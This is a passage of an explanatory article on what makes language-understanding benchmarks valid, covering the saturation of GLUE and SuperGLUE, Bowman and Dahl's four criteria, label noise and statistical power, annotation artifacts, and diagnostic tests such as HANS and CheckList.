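# Criteria for valid language-understanding benchmarks

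## What is a language-understanding benchmark, and why did GLUE and SuperGLUE stop being useful?

A language-understanding benchmark is a fixed collection of questions about text, with recorded answers and a scoring rule. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to work with language, have long used benchmarks to tell whether a new method beats an old one. In 2018 and 2019, GLUE and SuperGLUE became the standard benchmarks for English. By January 2021, the best systems scored higher on both than the people the organisers had paid to take the same tests. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) called evaluation for many language-understanding tasks "broken". Samuel Bowman had helped to build both benchmarks.

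### Tasks, benchmarks and test sets

Bowman and Dahl distinguish between a *task* and a *benchmark*, two words that people often use interchangeably. A task is a language skill that a system has to show in a given input and output format. A benchmark is one attempt to measure that skill with a particular dataset and scoring rule. Multiple-choice reading comprehension, for instance, is a task in which a system gets a passage and a question and has to pick the right answer from several candidates. Cosmos is a benchmark for that task, with a sample of passages and questions from English personal stories. Its scoring rule is accuracy, the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly. Another team could test the same task on encyclopedia articles and might well get a different ranking of systems. Bowman and Dahl concede that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully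 measures its task. But researchers can only run systems on benchmarks, so everything they conclude about a task depends on how well the benchmark measures it.

Most benchmark makers of this period collected a pool of items and divided it into a training set for teaching the system, a smaller development set for checking progress, and a test set held back for the final score. Without a separate test set, a system could get a perfect score by memorising the training answers. If training and test items come independently from the same pool, the test set is *IID* ("independent and identically distributed"). A score on an IID test set is a good estimate of how the system would do on more items from that pool, but a much weaker guide to how it would do on text from anywhere else. Any quirk of the pool also appears in both the training and test sets.

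The items and their labels often come from *crowdsourcing*, in which the benchmark's makers pay non-experts on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to write questions, answer them, or both. This is cheap enough that the makers can collect hundreds of thousands of examples.

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the most common task in this literature. A system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. RTE, an NLI dataset in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, combines the last two answers into "not entailment". In one RTE item, the first text is a news sentence reporting that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The second is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The correct label is "not entailment" because nothing in the news sentence implies an accident, even though Reeve did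 have a riding accident.

An item from the dataset MultiRC shows how a benchmark can test reading comprehension. In its paragraph, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One is sick and cannot come, but on the day all five turn up. The question is "Did Susan's sick friend recover?" and the system must mark each of five candidate answers as true or false. One true answer is "Yes, she was at Susan's party". No single sentence contains the answer, so a reader has to combine the friend's illness with her arrival at the party.

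### What GLUE and SuperGLUE contain

GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, put together nine English tasks from existing datasets, all of which take one sentence or a pair of sentences as input:

- Two concern single sentences: whether a string of words is grammatical English (CoLA) and whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2).
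- Three ask how close two sentences are in meaning. They use news sentences (MRPC), questions from the website Quora (QQP) and a mixture of sources (STS-B).
- Four are inference tasks: MNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI set covering ten kinds of text; QNLI, which asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question; RTE; and WNLI, which turns puzzles about what a pronoun refers to into NLI.

GLUE's training sets deliberately range in size from 634 examples (WNLI) to 393,000 (MNLI). A system that learned every task from scratch would do badly on the tasks with few examples, so the design favoured systems that carry general knowledge of English from one task to another.

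To enter, a team runs its system on the test questions and uploads the predictions to a website, which scores them and places the system on a public ranking called the *leaderboard*. For several tasks, the organisers held unpublished correct answers. SuperGLUE later limited entries to two a day and six a month to stop teams from tuning their systems to the hidden answers by trial and error.

The leaderboard ranks systems by a single number. Each task is scored by its own metric, usually accuracy, and some tasks have a second, often F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. The site averages the metrics within each task, then takes the unweighted average across tasks, so every task counts equally, whatever its size. WNLI has 146 test items and QQP has 391,000, so one WNLI item moves the GLUE score by nearly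 0.08 points, while one QQP item has almost no effect. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept this rule for the successor benchmark, *SuperGLUE*, because they had no fair way to weight the tasks.

SuperGLUE has eight tasks, with longer texts and more varied formats than GLUE. Its makers received about 30 proposals through an open call. For those that passed a first screening, they measured a human baseline (the score that people obtain on the test) and the score of BERT, then the leading kind of language model. Bowman and Dahl recall that the organisers had to leave out the large majority of the submissions because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. In one such dataset, PAWS, the system judges whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing; BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. The 2019 paper gives a wider range of reasons. Some proposals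 had restrictive licences or awkward formats, and some tasks were too hard to teach to crowdworkers. On others, people still beat BERT, but by too small a margin, such as 88.4% to 82.3% on judging whether a search query is well formed. Either way, researchers had offered the hardest suitable datasets they had, and few left enough room above BERT's score to measure further progress.

The table below lists the eight tasks that remained. For each task, it compares the scores of the 2019 starting point (a BERT system with extra training on related data), the human baseline and Vega v2. Zhong, Ding and colleagues, who built Vega v2, report in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022) that it led the SuperGLUE leaderboard on 8 October 2022. Where a task has two metrics, the table shows their average.

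| Task | What the system has to do | Test items | BERT system, 2019 | People | Vega v2, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answer a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,245 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| CB | NLI: is the writer committed to a clause inside a longer sentence? | 250 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| COPA | choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 500 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
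| MultiRC | mark each candidate answer about a paragraph true or false | 1,800 | 47.1 | 66.9 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD | fill in a name missing from a statement about a news story | 10,000 | 71.7 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| RTE | NLI: does one text follow from another? | 3,000 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 1,400 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 77.4 |
| WSC | does a pronoun refer to a given noun? | 146 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
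| Overall | | | 71.5 | 89.8 | 91.3 |

### How the scores ran out of room

When GLUE appeared in 2018, the best system its makers could train scored 70.0, and they concluded that the methods of the day could not solve it. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8. Google introduced BERT in October 2018, and the accompanying paper, *BERT* (2018), reported a score of 80.5. Developers first train BERT to predict hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. They then *fine-tune* it, which means training it briefly on labelled examples of one task. Nearly every later top-scoring model used some version of this method.

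GLUE had no human baseline until *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) tested crowdworkers, who received short instructions and 20 practice examples per task. They averaged 87.1. The best system scored 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and another reached 88.4 by early July. In under fifteen months, GLUE had gone from being beyond current methods to having a system score above the human baseline.

In that first wave, systems took longest to do well on WNLI, the pronoun task. In May 2019 none scored above 65.1%, the score for always giving the more common answer. Some researchers suspected that the dataset was faulty, and the BERT paper left it out of its averages as "problematic". But people scored 95.9% on it, and within a couple of months systems reached 90.4% with new training data. MNLI and RTE were the last two GLUE tasks on which people still led. A later Microsoft model, T-NLRv5, ended that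 lead, scoring 92.5% on MNLI against 92.4% for people, according to Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining*.

When SuperGLUE was released, its best baseline scored 18 points below people, a gap its makers thought would be hard to close. Slides for the model *DeBERTa* list later scores of 84.6 for Facebook's RoBERTa and 89.3 for Google's T5, half a point short of the human 89.8. Endicott's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* reported that a Google system called T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021. The next day Microsoft's DeBERTa took the lead with 90.3. That score came from several copies of the model working together, but Microsoft announced that a single copy also passed the human baseline, with 89.9. Bowman said in VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*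 that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin.

Both benchmarks had reached *saturation*, which means that top scores are so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems. That maximum is usually below 100 because some recorded answers are wrong or debatable, and nobody can measure it directly. A careful human baseline is the best available reference point, and once several systems have passed it, there is little reason to expect scores to rise much further.

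The SuperGLUE ranking of October 2022 gives little basis for saying which of its top two systems understood English better. Seven systems scored above the human baseline, all within one point of each other. Vega v2 led with 91.3, followed by ST-MoE-32B with 91.2. On the pronoun task, WSC, they scored 98.6 and 96.6, a difference of three items out of 146. Because all eight tasks count equally, those three items added a quarter of a point to Vega v2's overall score, about twice its whole lead. ST-MoE-32B was ahead on most of the other tasks.

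Vega v2 beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE by 1.5 points overall, but more than one of those points came from a single task, MultiRC. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, suspect that the human score on that task is too low. People still scored higher on COPA, WiC and WSC.

Systems also passed the human baseline on other leaderboards, including most of the English ones that guided the field's research. Declerck and colleagues found the human baseline in 23rd place on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles. But people still led by 8 points in 2023 on XTREME, which tests whether systems can transfer what they learn in one language to others.

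### High scores, simple mistakes

This mattered because the people closest to the benchmarks did not believe that the systems had really mastered the tasks. Some of their evidence came from GLUE itself. Alongside its nine tasks, GLUE has a *diagnostic set* of 1,100 NLI examples that each test a particular feature of language, such as double negation. The set does not count towards the overall score. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 1, NLP researchers scored 0.80 on a sample of the set. In July 2019, when the leading system had already passed the human baseline on GLUE's overall score, the best result on the diagnostic set was 0.42.

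In the 2020 talk *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, Bowman pointed out that "I ate pizza with olives" implies that I ate olives, but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not imply that I ate some friends. By then, T5 scored about as well as people on SuperGLUE, but it scored ten points below them on examples like these.

The gap later narrowed but did not close. SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic in a slightly different form. Declerck and colleagues list five leading systems, four of which scored between 67.8 and 72.9 on the diagnostic, compared with 76.6 for people. The fifth, Vega v2, scored −0.4, which is what guessing would produce, probably because the team uploaded filler for a part that did not affect its rank.

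This hand-picked diagnostic set is limited as evidence because experts chose the examples for being tricky, and the GLUE paper warned that results on it need not reflect performance on ordinary text. A system could fail on double negation and still handle nearly everything that people write. But other researchers had also found that systems at the top of the leaderboards could fail dramatically on simple cases of the skills the leaderboards were supposed to measure. Microsoft's own announcement of DeBERTa's record said that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

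In a November 2019 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman had already wondered whether such weaknesses were also present in the ordinary test sets but "drowned in the noise". If so, a researcher who fixed one of them would have built a better system but might have seen no change in its benchmark score.

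## What did Bowman and Dahl argue a good benchmark must do?

In their 2021 position paper, which reports no new experiments, Bowman and Dahl start from the worry that saturated benchmark scores did not reflect the simple mistakes systems still made. High scores would be fine if systems had mastered the tasks, because researchers could move on to harder ones. Mistakes would also be acceptable if they lowered the scores, because the benchmarks would then be working.

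In a talk on Bowman and Dahl's paper, Bowman said the lack of a trusted score also harmed two groups of researchers. Machine-learning researchers from outside NLP had no accepted way to prove that a new method helped with language, so they might work on something else. NLP specialists could keep publishing by devising a new test for each paper, but a researcher who chooses the test after building the system can choose one that favors it.

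### The four criteria

Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria and attached a remedy to each:

- *Validity.* A good score should mean that a system does the task dependably on the kind of text that the benchmark covers. This calls for more research on how to design datasets and collect items.
- *Reliable labels.* Test items should have accurate, unambiguous labels. Benchmark makers should check them thoroughly enough to remove the mistakes and deal properly with ambiguous items.
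- *Statistical power.* A benchmark should be able to detect any difference between two systems that researchers would care about. Test sets need to be much harder, much larger, or both.
- *Social bias.* A benchmark should reveal plausibly harmful biases and should not reward people for building biased systems. The remedy is to develop *auxiliary bias tests*, separate test sets that each isolate one kind of bias, and to get researchers to report the results.

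Validity is the hardest of these to define precisely, and Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test for it. They give three minimum requirements. The items should reflect the full range of words and constructions people use in the chosen domain. The items should plausibly test every skill the task needs. The data should have few *annotation artifacts*, accidental patterns that reveal the label, so that no system can get near the human score by exploiting them.

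Bowman and Dahl also conclude that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should come with a similar improvement on any other valid and reasonable test of the same task and domain. The word "reasonable" excludes tests such as one assembled entirely from a single system's mistakes. If two benchmarks for the same task rank systems differently, at least one has a problem, but the disagreement does not show which.

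Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad-domain task met all four criteria in 2021. They supported this claim with examples of each kind of failure, not a review of every benchmark, so it is plausible but not proven. In the 2020 talk, Bowman had set out an earlier version of the criteria, which required that people be able to score at least 99% and that a benchmark have at least 100,000 items. SuperGLUE was far from meeting either requirement. The 2021 paper sets no fixed thresholds and makes the required size depend on how hard the items are.

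### Repair or replace?

Bowman and Dahl's central claim is that researchers can repair these faults while keeping fixed IID test sets, because each fault has its own cause, such as repetitive writing by crowdworkers, careless checking, too few items, or stereotypes in the source text. Drawing the test set from a different pool would not correct wrong labels, for example. Others wanted to drop the fixed IID format. The makers of DynaBench, a platform launched in 2020, asked people to write items that fool a current model. Bowman and Dahl thought this approach guaranteed low scores but not better measurement.

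Artifacts are a difficult case because IID testing does hide them. Linzen (2020) made this point a year earlier in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*. Crowdworkers asked to contradict "the man is sleeping" often just add "not". A system trained on their sentences learns that "not" signals a contradiction, and this shortcut also works on the test set because the same process produced both sets. It fails on a pair such as "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", where the second sentence follows from the first. Linzen doubted that anyone could build a dataset free of such patterns, and proposed instead teaching systems the task on separate data and testing them on controlled examples that experts write to show how a competent reader should answer.

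Bowman and Dahl argued that experts tend to write examples of phenomena they already study, so a test made of such examples is good for diagnosing particular weaknesses but gives a skewed picture of the whole task. They preferred to keep crowdworkers and have experts help reduce artifacts.

Whether that is enough depends on how many artifacts survive careful collection, and here their own evidence was mixed. Bowman reported in the talk on Bowman and Dahl's paper that experts who reviewed incoming data could easily suppress particular artifacts, but that it was harder to make systems trained on the data do better on text from elsewhere. So the case for keeping IID tests is strong for label errors and small test sets, and weaker for artifacts. (Many later test suites have no training set of their own, which changes the terms of this dispute.)

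### What the paper covers and what it leaves out

Bowman and Dahl's aim is mainly scientific. They want to measure progress towards machines that understand everyday text thoroughly and reliably, always within a specific task, language variety and topic domain. A benchmark that met their criteria could support the claim, for example, that system A answers questions about American personal stories better than system B, but not that A understands English better in general.

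Bowman and Dahl's criteria leave out efficiency in computing and data use. Bowman considered efficiency a separate question and thought that people who run these systems already have good reasons to care about cost. Linzen thought data efficiency was central. He estimated that Google's T5 had trained on about 130 billion words and BERT on 3.3 billion, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. A leaderboard that ignores these differences compares combinations of design, data and computing power. That is acceptable for finding out which finished system does the task better, but it gives little evidence about which design is better at learning language.

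Bowman and Dahl also set aside *few-shot learning*, in which a system gets only a handful of training examples. They are interested in excellent performance, and someone who wants that will usually be willing to collect more data. Restricting the examples would have been an easy way to make old benchmarks hard again, and they accept that success under such limits is clear evidence of skill.

Bowman and Dahl include social bias in their criteria, although it fits the scientific aim less well. They accept that a system can understand language well and still be prejudiced, citing RoBERTa and T5 as examples and ordinary human behaviour as an even better one. They include bias on ethical grounds, because researchers share trained models widely and a system built for an experiment can easily end up in a product where its biases hurt people.

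### Three conditions of measurement and one of responsible use

A benchmark can meet any three of the criteria and fail the fourth. For example, an NLI test might have 100,000 carefully checked pairs and a good set of bias tests beside it, but fail only on validity because a model can identify most of the contradictions from the word "not". Its scores would be precise and repeatable, but they would largely measure the ability to spot that word.

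Labels can undermine a benchmark even when its sentence pairs are varied and free of artifacts. Suppose many pairs resemble Bowman and Dahl's example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". People's answers depend on what they count as a sandwich. A system trained on thousands of labels can learn which answer most annotators give, and so outscore every individual person without understanding the sentences any better.

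A benchmark can lack statistical power even if every item is perfect. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, two systems have true accuracies of 91% and 90%, and exactly one of them is right on a tenth of the items. On about one such test in six, the worse system will tie or beat the better one by chance.

Two systems could both score 95% on a large, clean reading test in which the passage always contains the answer. Suppose someone then gives them a passage about a theft that mentions two people but doesn't say who did it. One system replies that it cannot tell, and the other names the person with the foreign-sounding name. The benchmark correctly ranks the two systems as equally good at finding answers in passages, but it gives people who might use the second system no warning of this bias.

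Validity, reliable labels and statistical power are therefore conditions of measurement, while the bias criterion is mostly a condition of responsible use. Bias can also affect measurement, because a stereotype can be an artifact. If a pronoun test comes from text in which nearly all nurses are women, a system can link "she" to "the nurse" without using the rest of the sentence. Its score then overstates its understanding, so the bias is also a validity problem.

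The boundary also depends on the test's purpose. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a test gives only inductive evidence that a system understands well enough for the purposes of the people relying on it. If a hospital's purpose includes treating all patients alike, bias is part of what its test has to measure. For Bowman and Dahl's narrower scientific aim, measuring bias remains an extra requirement.

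The three measurement criteria overlap too. Label errors can damage either power or validity, depending on where they fall. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, give a formula for tasks with two possible answers. Let *b* be the share of items that only the better system gets right, and *w* the share that only the worse one gets right. The true gap between them is *b* − *w*. If the labels on these items are correct with probability *q*, the expected gap on the test is

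(2*q* − 1)(*b* − *w*).

With *b* = 10%, *w* = 6% and *q* = 0.9, a true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.2. The better system still tends to score higher, but random errors reduce the statistical power to detect the difference. Bowman likewise said that unbiased noise was not such a big problem.

Errors that favour one system are much worse. Suppose the labels are correct on 70% of the items that only the better system gets right, but on 98% of those that only the worse one gets right, perhaps because the worse system has learned the annotators' mistakes. The expected gap is then 0.4 × 10 − 0.96 × 6, or about −1.8 points, so the worse system will probably score higher. A larger test set makes that result more likely.

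Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* applies the theory of educational testing to AI benchmarks. In that theory, "reliability" means the share of the variation in responses that comes from real differences between the test-takers. Noisy labels and too few items both lower it, so reliability in this sense involves two of Bowman and Dahl's criteria.

### How the criteria pull against each other

Bowman and Dahl recommend several annotators per item to catch mistakes. On a fixed budget, though, ten labels per item leave money for at most a tenth as many items as one label each, so better labels cost power. (They put the price of having both, for a large NLI test, at over $1 million.)

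Dorner and Hardt prove that, for large enough budgets, collecting one label per item rather than several is the best way to find the better of two systems on a two-answer task, unless the label errors work against the better system. A computer search over more than four billion combinations of values suggested that this also holds for small budgets. For example, suppose that each annotator is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which by the formula above makes the expected gap 1.32 times as large. But the same number of labels then covers only a third as many items, so the random variation in the gap grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which makes the better system harder to identify.

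That result concerns only ranking, so it weakens Bowman and Dahl's argument less than it seems to. If single labels are right 80% of the time, a perfect system scores about 80, and nobody can tell from the score how much room for improvement remains. The proof also ignores the time it takes to write items. If an expert spends ten minutes writing and labelling an item, and each further label takes one minute, two more labels add only a fifth to the time. By the same rough arithmetic, they are well worth collecting. Extra annotators make most sense for hard items, which tend to take longer to write.

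The balance changes again if a benchmark keeps its ambiguous items and asks systems to predict how people's answers will split, an option that Bowman and Dahl also suggest. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used patterns from real datasets to simulate comparisons between two systems, one of which matched the human answers more closely. For social media comments that people had rated as toxic or not, separating the systems by accuracy took at least 2,500 labels in total, and one label per comment worked best. With a metric that compares the whole spread of answers, 1,000 labels were enough, but 120 people per comment worked best.

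A thousand labels at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments. Eight comments cannot represent the language of social media, so this design would fail badly on validity even though it does well on power and disagreement. The simulation could not detect this problem because it did not model coverage of different kinds of language. It also treated every rating as independent, but real annotators carry their habits from item to item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for those habits raises the budget needed. For one metric on a set of chatbot conversations, it also raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100.

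Bowman and Dahl point out that a test of moderate size has enough statistical power if its items are both reliable and hard for current systems, whereas a test of easy items has to be far larger. But reliability and difficulty can conflict, because what makes an item hard often makes its answer debatable. In the MultiRC story about Susan's party, the recorded answer is that the sick friend has recovered, but a careful reader could object that people do go to parties while ill.

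Discarding every item on which annotators disagree would solve the label problem, but it would also tend to remove hard items and whole areas of language where meaning is open to interpretation. Bowman and Dahl suggest partly avoiding this in multiple-choice tests by putting one debatable answer among others that are plainly wrong. For example, a sound system should choose the debatable "she had recovered" over the plainly wrong "she had moved abroad". This makes the label reliable but also makes the item easier.

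Fixes from other researchers have similar side effects. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) surveyed proposed fixes for benchmarks and found that they often deal with a few faults and neglect the rest. For instance, benchmark makers can change the names, numbers or sentence order in an item to catch systems that have memorised it, but it is hard to be sure that the correct answer is still the same.

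The remedy for bias largely avoids these conflicts because auxiliary tests don't change the main test set. They can include passages like the one about the theft, which a main test might exclude for having no clear answer. But they use money and expert time that could go to the main test, and they only help if researchers run them and report the results.

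## Does the test set cover the language it is meant to test?

Bowman and Dahl consider a test of reading comprehension on Wikipedia valid only if it covers all the skills that readers need to understand Wikipedia paragraphs. They set three minimum requirements, each of which rules out a different flaw. A test set drawn entirely from sports articles would lack many of the words and constructions used in Wikipedia. A test set with varied articles but only "who" and "when" questions would not test whether a system can follow an explanation. If the longest answer were usually correct, a system could score well without reading the passage.

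A test set can also contain a construction without really testing it. About 18% of the film-review sentences in SST-2's development set include a negation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of these correctly. But BERT failed on 74% and RoBERTa on 30% of sentences written for the paper in which a negation reverses a compliment several words later, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Many of the negated film reviews probably contain other signs of the writer's opinion, so a system can ignore the negation and still be right.

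### Natural, expert-written and crowdsourced items

Text that people wrote for their own purposes is hard to turn into test items, though it seems the safest source because no benchmark maker has decided what to leave out. NLI needs pairs of sentences and reading comprehension needs passages with questions, and such pairs rarely occur naturally in a form that isolates the skill. Some benchmarks use questions that people typed into a search engine, but Bowman and Dahl object that people ask a product only what they think it can answer. Any text will do for tasks such as guessing a missing word, but many of the gaps test factual knowledge. Completing "The capital of Australia is ..." depends more on knowing the fact than on understanding English. Makers of such benchmarks therefore filter their items heavily, which gives up much of the advantage of natural text.

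Experts who write test items favour the phenomena they already study, and they cannot easily write enough varied items for a large test. They also belong to the community whose systems the test will grade, which gives that community close control over its own evaluation. Some researchers have tried to widen coverage by working from lists of comprehension skills compiled outside NLP. Bowman and Dahl think this is worth pursuing but doubt that suitable lists exist for most tasks.

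Crowdworkers are cheaper, and simple instructions keep the experts' special interests out of the data. The trouble is that someone who writes hundreds of items for a small fee each has good reason to find a quick formula and repeat it. (A fourth source, adversarial filtering, keeps only items that a reference model gets wrong, which removes many formulaic items but can also remove skills that the model has mastered.)

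### Guessing the label from half the item

In NLI, the given sentence is the *premise* and the sentence to be judged is the *hypothesis*. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen. So a classifier given only the hypotheses should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained such a classifier on MNLI and on SNLI, an older crowdsourced dataset whose premises are photo captions. They used fastText, a simple program that classifies a sentence by the words and pairs of neighbouring words it contains. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI right, while always choosing the most common label would get 34% and 35%.

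Crowdworkers relied on formulas, which explains much of this. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog". For neutral sentences, they added a reason or purpose that the caption did not mention. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's sample premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", and its sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

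Gururangan and colleagues then tested three NLI models that saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that fastText had got right and 72.7% on the rest. That gap probably overstates the effect of artifacts, because the items that fastText missed may also be harder or more often mislabelled. Deleting the easy items can create new artifacts. If a benchmark maker removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a clue to the other two classes.

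Datasets generated by software can contain such clues too, not just those written by crowdworkers. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier on only the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. One of the six was SPR, which software had generated from existing linguistic annotations. The classifier scored 86.6% on SPR, while the best published result for systems that saw both sentences was 80.6%. It did no better than guessing the most common label on the other four datasets, but each of those has about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so it may have had too few examples to learn from.

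A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains clues to the label, but not that a particular system relies on them. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MNLI only at test time. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all fell to between 35% and 36%, about the score from always guessing the most common label. This is some evidence that they used the premise, but a model that has never seen an item without a premise might also give every such item the same label. A low hypothesis-only score can mislead too, because careless labeling would also produce one. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) raised this possibility about its own alternative ways of collecting NLI pairs, which had lower hypothesis-only scores than the standard method.

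### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

Some clues depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist only of words from the premise, but just 0.2% of other hypotheses do. A system could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set designed to detect this shortcut and two narrower versions of it.

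A test item might pair the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A system that uses word overlap finds every word of the hypothesis in the premise and answers "entailment". But in the premise the judge pays the actor, so the correct answer is "not entailment". If the premise is instead "The judge was paid by the actor", the system gives the same answer, and it is correct. A benchmark with only items like the second could not distinguish this shortcut from an understanding of who paid whom.

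A system loses very little accuracy on MNLI by relying on word overlap to predict entailment. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 support this shortcut and 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a system can handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. BERT was the best, with 84% accuracy on MNLI's own test. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS.

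| Shortcut: the premise entails... | Item on which the shortcut fails | BERT when the answer is "entailment" | BERT when the answer is "not entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

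BERT got every item like the one about the actor and the judge wrong. On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers scored 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers found the sentences difficult, but they did about equally well whether the answer was "entailment" (75%) or "not entailment" (77%), so the shortcut does not explain their mistakes.

The researchers then retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. The retrained model got essentially every HANS item right, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the MNLI test set barely reflected a large change in how the model handled these sentences. Part of the improvement on HANS came from familiarity with the templates. On another team's word-overlap items, the retrained model's accuracy on "not entailment" rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

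### CheckList

HANS tests one suspicion about one task. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a general procedure, and borrowed one from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program separately. Their method, CheckList, starts from a table. The rows are abilities such as negation, word order and the sequence of events, and the columns are three kinds of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple items with known answers, usually made by filling in a template.
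- An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a system calls the tweet positive.
- A *directional test* makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

The last two kinds need no labels, because they only compare a system's answers before and after the change.

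One of the models tested was a large version of BERT with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages. It failed on every item like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?" and on 67% of items like "Jacob is shorter than Kimberly. Who is taller?" Commercial opinion-detection systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

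These rates show that a weakness exists, but not how often it matters in practice, because the researchers reported tests with high failure rates and template sentences are simpler and more uniform than most real text. There is more direct evidence that the procedure helps people find weaknesses. Eighteen NLP practitioners each spent two hours testing a BERT model on pairs of questions from Quora. The six who were given CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found 6.2 significant faults on average, while the six without any help found 2.2.

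### How later models do

All these failures come from models from 2020 or earlier. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4, released in 2023, on items that target the same three shortcuts. With no examples to learn from, GPT-4 got 100% of the "not entailment" items right for word overlap, 73.5% for runs of words and 80% for clauses. Word overlap alone therefore did not mislead even GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4 did worse on a set that targets shortcuts based on negation, scoring 54.3% compared with 85.6% on ordinary NLI items.

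Recent HANS results mostly concern smaller models trained on MNLI, so they reveal little about the leading systems of 2026. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models trained on a small part of MNLI got 39% and 45% of the "not entailment" items right, below the 50% expected from guessing. A new training method raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%. *UNMASK* (2026) retested a small BERT model, which scored 9.5% on the word-overlap traps, and 54% after a procedure that finds shortcuts and trains the model to discount them. GPT-4's much better result came without fine-tuning on MNLI, which suggests that this training is part of the problem.

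Word overlap may still matter in less artificial tests. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) examined NLI pairs containing metaphors and found that models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, tended to do worse when the two sentences shared fewer words. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences, so the link with word overlap could partly reflect harder items.

### Correcting the test set with contrast sets

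Benchmark makers can keep a crowdsourced test set and add items that reveal when a system relies on accidental clues. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changed. An original item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. Small edits leave most of the accidental clues in place, so a system that relied on them will tend to repeat its original answer.

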